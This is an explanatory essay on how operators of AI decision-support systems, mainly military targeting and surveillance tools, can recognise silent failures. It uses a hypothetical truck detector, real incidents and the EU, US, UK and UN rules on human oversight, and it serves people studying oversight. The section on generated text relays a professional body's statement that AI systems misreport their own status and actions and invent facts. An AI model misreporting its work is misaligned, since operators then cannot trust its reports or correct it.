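# Handing AI outputs to end users: how operators learn to recognise when a system is not functioning as intended

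## What is handed over, to whom, and how AI systems fail in use

Most organisations that adopt an AI system did not build it. One group trains the model, another fits it into existing computers and procedures, and a third acts on its outputs. The handover is the transfer of the system to this third group, along with the knowledge they need to use it and to recognise when it has stopped working properly.

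In an invented example, a company (the developer) trains an image detector to draw a box around each military truck in a satellite photograph. A contractor (the integrator) connects the detector to an army's image archive and map display. An intelligence headquarters (the deployer) puts it into service, and a cell of six analysts there (the operators) looks at the boxed photographs and reports where the trucks are. The detector is a decision-support system, meaning that an analyst may accept or reject any box it draws.

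Each party knows things the others do not. The developer knows that nearly all the training photographs showed dry ground in summer, and that the detector confused trucks with shipping containers in tests. The integrator knows that the map display hides every box with a confidence score below 60%. Only the headquarters knows whether a report leads to a second satellite pass or an air strike, and how many analysts work the night shift. The analysts know the area, and one of them remembers that the farm by the crossroads stores shipping containers.

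When an analyst opens a photograph with no boxes on it, she cannot tell from the screen whether the detector found nothing or found a truck with 55% confidence and the display hid it. The developer has never seen the display and could not have warned her, so a document that describes only the model would leave out this ambiguity.

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) places integrators in a "sandwich position" between developers and users. The paper concerns AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war rather than AI that finds trucks, but the division of labour is the same. Müller and colleagues argue that people overlook integrators while things go well and tend to blame either "design faults" or "user error" after a failure. Both explanations would be wrong for the hidden truck. They rate developers as weak on the system's purpose in its setting and on emergency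 plans, and users as weak on understanding outputs and drawing the right inferences from them. They rate integrators higher on most counts, but also weak on emergency plans. These ratings come from the three researchers' experience of advising technical people, not from a survey, so they are best read as an informed guess about where a handover will have gaps.

### What "functioning as intended" means

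An analyst can say that the detector has stopped working as intended only if someone has already written down what was intended. That record must include the detector's purpose (marking trucks for a person to check), its operating conditions (such as daylight photographs of dry ground taken from nearly overhead), and its error rate measured under those conditions. For example, the developer's tests might show that 10% of boxes surround something other than a truck.

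On a day with 200 boxes, the analysts should then expect about 20 false ones. A box around a container at the farm is one of those 20, and it is not a malfunction. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, quotes an international standard that defines a failure as an event in which a system does not perform a required function "within specified limits". Twenty false boxes in 200 is within the limit, but the analyst still has to catch each one, since a false report does the same damage whether or not the developer predicted its frequency. She rejects the container and carries on, but if 60 of the day's boxes turn out to be false, she should also tell someone.

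The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems, defines failure more widely, as any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality". The possible causes it lists include human error, faulty interaction between person and machine, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations, as well as coding errors. The directive covers weapons, not an analyst's software, but the word "perceived" would be worth borrowing because it means an operator can report a suspected loss of function as a failure without first proving it.

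Both definitions depend on someone having tested the system. If nobody has measured an error rate or stated the conditions, operators can only compare the output with their own expectations.

### Five kinds of trouble

| Trouble | Example from the truck detector | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown with no output | The server stops | An error message or an empty screen |
| Ordinary error within operating conditions | The detector boxes a container on a clear summer photograph | A normal-looking box |
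| Use outside operating conditions | Somebody runs the detector on photographs of snow | Normal-looking boxes, many of them wrong |
| Stale or corrupted input | The archive supplies last month's photograph under today's date | Accurate boxes around trucks that have since left |
| Drift | Over half a year the enemy switches to a lorry that the training photographs did not include | Slightly fewer boxes each month, all of them plausible |

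Only the breakdown is reliably visible. All the others can be silent failures, wrong outputs that look normal and trigger no warning. How noticeable they are depends on who is looking. The analyst who knows the farm will spot the container. Anyone can see snow, but only someone who knows that the developer tested on dry ground will see why it matters. A stale photograph is detectable if the display shows a reliable capture date. Drift is hard to see in any single output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates "real-time" oversight, in which someone checks individual outputs, from "systemic" oversight, in which someone examines the accumulated record, and places drift in the second.

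An Air Force experiment shows how sharply performance can fall outside tested conditions. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental target-recognition program did well in perfect conditions, but its performance fell steeply after a subtle change. In a Military Times article on the same 2021 case, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that the program was roughly 25% accurate in real conditions but rated its own confidence at 90%. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, the source for both articles. The program never reached the field, so these figures cannot represent military detectors in general, but they do show that a high confidence score is no evidence that an input lies within the operating conditions.

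The missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a recent case of stale input. Two US Tomahawks killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by about 2017, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. An American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but sources cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) said the analyst typed the note into a tool with no link to the official database, and it never reached commanders. Others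 reviewed the building several times in later years without updating the entry.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation also blame compressed planning, cuts in civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI. Some personnel at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data and targeting platform, to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing indicated its software was the cause. The Free Press Journal reports that people familiar with the contracts said the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but that users can come to expect more of a tool than its contract promises.

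These statements are compatible. If all of them are true, a contract specified that Maven would not check the age of its inputs, but some of the people who used it did not know this. How much the software contributed is still uncertain, because the accounts come from unnamed officials, the Pentagon has not released its report, and the same out-of-date entry could have misled a planner working without AI.

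### Relying too much, relying too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. The analyst who reports the container as a truck makes an error of commission. If she stops searching the parts of a photograph that have no boxes, she risks an error of omission.

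During the 2003 Iraq war, an American crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both people on board, after their Patriot air-defence system classified it as an incoming missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the event and adds that a Royal Air Force inquiry found several causes, including how Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing, so the crew's trust in the system is only part of the explanation. Kahn and colleagues illustrate errors of omission with the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

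The bias can occur without AI, and even without an operator at a screen. Kahn and colleagues also cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People who trusted the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the system was wrong.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which an operator rejects an automated output they should have followed. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contains a possible military example. In tests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran with AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. It is hard to say whether this was aversion in the strict sense, because the assistant never ran and so gave no advice for the pilot to follow or reject.

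Disuse and misuse can have the same cause. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, imagine an air traffic controller whose scheduling software recommends landing sequences that she cannot understand in the time she has. After a few of these, she may stop reading the recommendations, which they call disuse, or follow them without understanding them, which is misuse. Telling her to be more sceptical would correct the misuse but make her more likely to ignore the recommendations altogether.

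The aim is appropriate reliance, which for Gaube and colleagues means intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting the system where it works well. An overall acceptance rate cannot show whether users have achieved this. If 180 of a detector's 200 boxes are right and an analyst accepts 180, her acceptance rate matches the detector's accuracy, but she may have accepted all 20 false boxes and rejected 20 true ones.

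### Notice, interpret, decide

Catching a failure means telling signal from noise, and Gaube and colleagues analyse it using signal detection theory from psychology. There must first be a cue, which the operator has to notice and interpret before deciding whether to intervene.

Suppose the archive has supplied an old photograph. If the integrator left the capture date off the display, the analyst has no date to notice. If the date is in small grey type in a corner, she may overlook it. If she sees it but assumes the detector uses a more recent photograph, she will think the old date is harmless. And if she understands that the boxes are out of date, she still needs the time and authority to hold back the report. A failure at any of these points produces the same bad report, so the finding that "the operator missed it" explains little.

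Signal detection theory also separates an operator's skill from her caution. Of the day's 200 boxes, 20 are false. One analyst rejects boxes on slight suspicion, catching 18 of the false ones but wrongly rejecting 36 of the 180 true ones. A colleague requires stronger evidence, so he catches only 12 false boxes but wrongly rejects just 5 true ones. The standard measure of skill is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of false boxes caught, F is the share of true boxes wrongly rejected, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Her d′ is about 2.1 and his is about 2.2, so they are almost equally good at telling trucks from containers but differ in how much evidence they require. The better approach depends on whether a missed truck is worse than a false report, which the headquarters, as deployer, must decide. Better training or a clearer display can raise d′,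 so that an analyst catches more false boxes without rejecting more true ones.

The reports on Minab disagree about which step failed. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts calling for old information to be re-verified, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN. On that account, people saw the alerts, understood them and decided to proceed. On Bloomberg's account, some staff were waiting for a flag that, if Palantir is right, Maven was not required to raise. Both accounts may be true, for different people or different software. They call for different remedies, because another on-screen warning would have helped the staff who were waiting for one but done little for commanders who were already overriding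 warnings.

### Why generated text fails silently

When a server crashes, the crash itself alerts the operator, and an error code shows roughly where to look. A language model gives no such signal when its answer is wrong. It generates text from likely continuations of the preceding words, and because this process is the same whether the result is true or false, false sentences are as grammatical as true ones.

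Suppose the integrator adds a language model that writes a daily summary of the truck boxes, and one morning the photographs of the northern sector fail to load. On the map, the sector would be blank, and an analyst would ask why. The summary may read that there was no significant movement in the north, which gives the operator no sign that the photographs are missing.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, lists several such faults in *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026): AI systems make up facts, summarise gathered information poorly and misreport their own status and actions. Misreporting is especially awkward for an operator because the obvious check, asking the system whether it read every file, produces another generated answer that may also be wrong. The statement asks Congress for restrictions, and its evidence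 on invented facts includes a 2024 study of ChatGPT and Bard, so it is a poor guide to how often current models err. But a lower error rate would not make the remaining errors easier to see.

Inconsistent output is also a less reliable sign of a fault when a system generates text. If a fixed detector draws different boxes on the same photograph in two runs, something is probably wrong. Generative systems randomise their outputs by design, as Larwood and colleagues note, so a different answer to the same question may be normal.

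When AI produces outputs faster, people have more to check. In an Air Force experiment, AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans were wrong, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said that, for the foreseeable future, people would have to make sure the plans were viable. If checking a plan takes a tenth as long as writing one by hand, it takes 40 times as long as generating one with AI.

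Operators can check an output more easily when they already know what a good answer looks like. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Luke Cropsey expects operators to manage in narrow uses, where they "still have a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. An analyst can look inside a box drawn on an image and see whether it contains a truck or a container. The analyst can't check a paragraph about why the trucks moved in the same way, though later events may prove it wrong. Müller and colleagues argue that advice on whether to start a war can't be checked even afterwards, because nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise.

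## What laws and military directives require

How much anyone must tell the six analysts about their truck detector depends on which army they serve in. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but it exempts military systems. The main American directive covers weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only marks trucks for an analyst. British defence policy covers every defence project that includes AI, but the Ministry of Defence concedes that the policy is partly an aspiration.

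### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without further national legislation. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for ranking job applicants, assessing welfare claims and recognising faces at a distance. The Act uses "provider" for the company that puts a system on the market, usually its developer.

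Suppose a benefits office buys software that flags claims as possible fraud. Article 13 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the company selling it to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the software's intended purpose, its accuracy in tests, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the input data it needs, and the information a clerk needs to interpret a flag. If the company knows that the software errs more often on claims from self-employed people, the instructions must include that.

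Under Article 14, as worded on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 14*), the company must supply the software in a way that lets the clerk who checks the flags do five things. She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"; remain aware of automation bias; interpret the output correctly; disregard or reverse an output in any particular case; and stop the system in a safe state. The list covers noticing, interpreting and deciding, the steps at which the analyst with the month-old photograph could go wrong.

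This duty falls on the company, so a clerk who misses an error has not breached Article 14. The article requires the company to give her the abilities it describes, but only "as appropriate and proportionate", and people will disagree about what that means for a given system. It prescribes a checking procedure only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if two checks are considered disproportionate.

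The benefits office has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, monitor the software, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the software endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the company and the authorities. Authority matters because a clerk who recognises a bad flag but needs a manager's permission to overrule it cannot do what Article 14 describes.

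Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if somebody has died. The deployer must tell the provider immediately. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a breach of fundamental rights, so an error that an operator catches in time does not count. Such errors are good evidence of how a system fails, but the authorities will not learn of them through Article 73.

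The Act has no separate category for integrators. Under Article 25, a contractor becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. It is debatable whether a display that hides every flag below 60% confidence counts as a substantial modification. If it does not, the instructions may omit that setting.

The high-risk duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 is in a later chapter, but it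 also concerns high-risk systems, so in practice it will probably matter only from the same dates.

Article 2(3) excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. If the developer of the truck detector also sold it to a police force, the exclusion would not cover the police's use.

### American military rules

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the whole department, including the military services and combatant commands. It requires a weapon's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must also set up training so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is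 trying to defeat it.

Unlike Article 14, the directive also places a duty on operators. Garamone (2023) reported for the Pentagon in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Operators can hardly take appropriate care with a system whose limits nobody has explained, so this duty depends on the training. NOTUS points out in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive contains no testing protocols specific to AI.

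The directive is an internal order, not a statute, so the executive can rewrite it, and President Trump has told the Pentagon to do so. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. No new version appears to have become public by October, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had also approved rules in this area, but they are not binding unless Congress passes them into law.

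The Pentagon may have reissued the directive without publishing it. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the department revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing the new version. The doctrine describes a person initiating each action today, and a future in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Operators would then have to notice faults in actions already under way, and would depend much more on status feedback and a working off switch. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

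For the truck detector, other parts of NSPM-11 matter more than the weapons directive. The memorandum rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, along with the associated guidance, and ordered a new policy within 90 days for all AI in national security systems. It gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until 3 October, to develop and implement a curriculum that teaches relevant personnel the capabilities and limitations of current AI. It also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify a system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This should stop a developer from quietly replacing the detector's model, but a contracting office could still approve a new model without anyone telling the analysts on the night shift.

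A 2021 Pentagon memo also sets out six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, published a review of their use on 14 October 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." Her office surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

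These answers are a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is, because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of those surveyed were at an early stage. Still, an official who does not know whether anyone will continue to monitor for drift cannot tell operators whom to ask about it. The division that manages education on the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

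### British defence policy

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to all defence projects that include AI, so it would cover the truck detector if the headquarters were British. This internal policy binds the ministry's staff and uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice.

A nominated person in each of the ministry's top-level organisations is responsible for ensuring that everyone who works with AI is suitably qualified and experienced for their role and for the kind of AI involved. That person must consult the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer about training. Staff "should", rather than must, take the ministry's basic AI course alongside training for their role.

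The cover note describes the policy as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A British analyst without role-specific training therefore cannot assume that anyone has broken the rules, but she could reasonably ask to see the plan. The ministry has committed to reviewing the policy at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is due for review by November 2026.

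### International texts

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration covers military AI generally, including decision support. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, partly to reduce automation bias. It also calls on them to be able to detect and respond to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system. The declaration is not legally binding, and no body checks whether endorsing states follow it.

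A United Nations expert group has spent years working on a text about weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's provisional draft of 18 December, states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Other clauses cover understandable interfaces, training in the weapon's capabilities and limitations, and the means to deactivate it in time. A draft of July 2026 also required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In that paper, the Red Cross urged states to keep those requirements.

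UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian delegations had secured the removal of the words "predictably" and "reliably" and of a requirement that a person verify each target before a strike. Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes at a meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's chair told the same meeting that the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, which preserves part of the demand for predictability.

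Neither UNN nor Austria mentions the clause on automation bias. Anyone who wants to rely on the clause should check whether it appears in the final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

Even if the clause survived, it is not binding. The report recommends that a review conference in November 2026 endorse the text "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether it will become a treaty. Austria wants negotiations on a binding protocol. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding that the references to human judgement and control create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law.

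### American civilian agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, governs federal agencies' use of AI outside national security systems. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must train operators of these systems to interpret and act on the outputs, and must monitor the systems' performance after deployment. Where practicable, the system must have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. The memorandum binds agencies rather than their suppliers, so agencies must use their contracts to get the information their operators need from developers.

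M-25-21 still appears to be in force. NSPM-11 uses it as the model for the new national security policy, and the Department of Homeland Security refers to it in an AI directive revised in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the revised directive requires human oversight only for high-impact uses of AI. The earlier version required it for AI that affected safety or rights and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the directive, including its prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and governmentwide policy and the officer documents the reasons. A border official's safeguards may therefore depend on how somebody else classified the use of AI and whether any requirements were waived, and the handover should cover both.

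### Whether awareness of automation bias is enough

Article 14, the Political Declaration and the UN draft all refer to automation bias, but none sets out a method for reducing it. A duty of awareness is arguably too easy to meet. The company that sells the fraud software could add a paragraph to its instructions warning clerks not to rely too heavily on the flags. Clerks who read it would be aware of the bias but might still accept nearly every flag because 300 more claims are waiting. People can also ignore warnings they receive while using a system, as the driver in the 2016 Autopilot crash did with several alerts.

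Clerks who heed a warning about automation bias may also just reject more flags of every kind, which makes them more cautious but no better at telling good flags from bad ones. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. If that is right, a person who only knows about the bias is a weak safeguard.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that awareness is only one item on a list and that most of the responsibility falls on other people. The company must design the software, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. It must also build in oversight measures where technically feasible, specify measures for the benefits office to implement, or both. The office must choose competent people and give them authority. On this reading, a regulator could object to a screen that shows only a red flag and an "accept" button, or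 to an office that allows 20 seconds per claim, no matter how many warnings the clerks have read. The UN draft can be read similarly, since it calls for understandable interfaces as well as measures against bias.

The reply is right about who carries the duty, but it leaves open how much they must do. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no share of wrong flags that a clerk must catch, so a company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether a screen is adequate. Authorities and courts can begin to settle such disputes in December 2027 at the earliest. A deployer that wants to know sooner whether its oversight works will have to test its own operators.

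### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must comply | What operators must be told or able to do | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14, 26 and 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, except for exclusively military, defence or national security uses | Have instructions on accuracy and limits; detect anomalies, interpret outputs, override and stop the system | In force, but the high-risk duties apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
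| US Directive 3000.09 | The Department of Defense, for weapon systems | Understand the interface and the system's limits, see its status, switch functions off | 2023 version presumably in force; update was due by 3 September 2026 |
| US NSPM-11 | National security agencies | Receive training on AI's capabilities and limitations | In force; deadlines for follow-up policies and training fell in September and October 2026 |
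| Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI | Department of Defense projects, as guidance | No specific entitlement; encourages real-time monitoring | Current, but not a department instruction |
| UK JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence staff, for all AI projects | Have suitable qualifications and experience for their role | In force, partly as an aim; review due by November 2026 |
| Political Declaration | Endorsing states, voluntarily | Understand limits and automation bias; disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | Not legally binding |
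| UN expert group's text | Nobody yet | In the December 2025 draft: have training, clear interfaces and a means of deactivation | Final report, with changes, adopted 4 September 2026; not binding |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI, outside national security systems | Have training to interpret and act on outputs; have a fail-safe where practicable | Apparently in force |

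## Writing down what the system does and where it fails

Article 13 of the AI Act lists the subjects that instructions for use must cover, but a company could cover them all in a 60-page document that operators would not read during a night shift. Operators need a shorter document. For the truck detector, it would have nine entries: purpose, operating conditions, error rates, required inputs, known failure patterns, what the system does not check, limits on continuous use, how to stop it, and whom to call. The developer, the integrator and the headquarters each have to contribute what they know.

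### The nine entries

The purpose entry should rule out the wrong uses that people are likely to try. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital model that estimated, at admission, each patient's risk of dying during the stay, partly so that doctors could bring in palliative care early. During planning, somebody asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. This reminded the team of an earlier model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care, so a doctor who used the score to decide who needed treatment could have withheld that care from them. The truck detector's purpose entry should forbid the likely misuse, which is treating a photograph without boxes as proof that an area is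 empty.

Operating conditions must be ones an analyst can check against the photograph in front of her, such as dry ground. She can't check whether a photograph is "similar to the training data" if she has never seen that data. In a 2026 paper on autonomous weapons, ARI, an American policy group, reports that the image recognition in Project Maven at first had representative training data only from the American war in Afghanistan. It was little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, and the project needed satellite images of Ukraine to train it further. The entry should also separate conditions in which the detector did badly from those in which nobody tested it. An analyst should distrust the boxes in both cases, but she can know which mistakes to expect only if the detector was tested in those conditions.

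A single error rate can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose 20 of the detector's 200 boxes are false, and 11 of those false boxes are near container yards, where the detector drew only 20 boxes in total. The detector is then wrong on 55% of boxes near container yards and 5% of the 180 boxes elsewhere. An analyst who knows only the overall 10% rate will trust a box beside a container yard, although it is more likely to be wrong than right. She also needs to know what share of real trucks the detector misses, which nobody can work out from the boxes alone.

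The statistics developers use among themselves may not help her either. Sendak and colleagues criticise AUC, a common score in medical AI. AUC is the probability that a model will rank a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. It ignores how rare the condition is, and a clinician who has just received an alert cannot act on the score.

The entry on inputs covers what the detector needs, such as a minimum resolution and a capture date, and the maximum age of a photograph. The headquarters has to set the maximum age because it depends on what the report is for. The developer cannot set it, since the detector will box the trucks in a year-old photograph as accurately as in a new one. A six-hour-old photograph may be good enough for estimating how many vehicles a depot holds, but not for striking one of them. Buildings change more slowly than trucks move, but the Minab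 school shows that records of buildings need a maximum age too.

Operators may assume that a system checks whatever a careful colleague would check, so the document should list what the system does not check. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes a possible example in *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to one reconstruction, the ship's Aegis combat system had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the old number then passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they got data on the wrong aircraft, which may be why several of them reported that the airliner was descending. Or they may have misread its range as its altitude. If the reconstruction is right, the crew needed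 an alert or, failing that, a warning in the handover document that track numbers could change without notice.

The limit on continuous use is the longest time the system may run before somebody restarts it. If no test of the detector has run for more than 24 hours, the entry should give 24 hours as the limit.

Instructions for stopping a system should also cover what happens when somebody turns it back on. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army put launchers on standby so that crews would have to take a deliberate step before firing. According to ARI, a tactical director later ordered launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that this would trigger an automatic engagement, and the missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

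If the system has a backup mode, the entry should list the protections the operator loses by using it. The commander of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had grown used to running its navigation system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. He did this partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. In August 2017 the ship turned and collided with an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. According to Ding, investigators criticised the system's technical documentation as well as its touch-screen controls.

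The last entry should be one telephone number that somebody answers at night. An analyst who sees strange boxes cannot know whether the fault is in the archive, the display or the model. If she has to choose between three numbers, she has to diagnose the fault before she can report it.

### Turning a test result into an instruction

The known failure patterns are the hardest entry to write because they start as test results, which an analyst could understand and still not know what to do. For example, the developer of the truck detector might report that "precision falls to 0.45 in scenes with dense rectangular metallic objects". Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, so more than half are wrong in these scenes, which is the container problem again.

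A usable version gives her a condition she can recognise, the visible sign of the failure, and an action to take. The table shows three findings about the detector rewritten this way.

| Poor version | Condition | Visible sign | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Precision may be reduced in cluttered scenes." | Container yards, railway sidings, farms that store containers | A box around a plain rectangle with no cab | Zoom in on every box. Report a truck only if you can see a cab. |
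| "The model was validated on dry-ground imagery." | Snow anywhere in the photograph | None in the boxes, which look normal. Look at the ground. | Ignore the boxes and search the photograph yourself. Tell the shift leader. |
| "Detections below the confidence threshold are suppressed." | You are about to report that an area has no trucks | None. A hidden box looks the same as no box. | Switch the display to show all boxes, then search the photograph yourself. |

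Only the container entry has a sign in the output itself. The other entries should still include "none", so that the analyst knows normal-looking boxes don't prove the system is working. When there is no sign, the condition has to be something else she will notice, such as snow on the ground, a date, a number of hours or a decision she is about to make.

Writing the action down can also reveal a problem with the handover. If the integrator never built a switch that shows all boxes, nobody can follow the third entry, and it is better to find that out while drafting the document. If half of the winter photographs contain snow, six analysts will have to do a lot of searching by hand to follow the second entry, and the headquarters should know that before winter.

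### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the battery's clock. The Patriot did not use machine learning, but its maintainers knew about a silent failure and warned its operators in words the operators could not act on.

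When a Patriot's radar picked up something that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where the object should appear next and then examined only that area, known as the range gate. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer converted to seconds. A tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost a small amount of time for every tick.

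According to the GAO's figures, the clock was wrong by 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. It had ticked 3.6 million times by then, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. The error grew in proportion to the running time, and it mattered because a Scud travels a long way in a third of a second.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
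| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts correspond to a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere in its report, the GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.

The Army's Patriot Project Office, in Huntsville, Alabama, learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, from Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders did use them. Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February.

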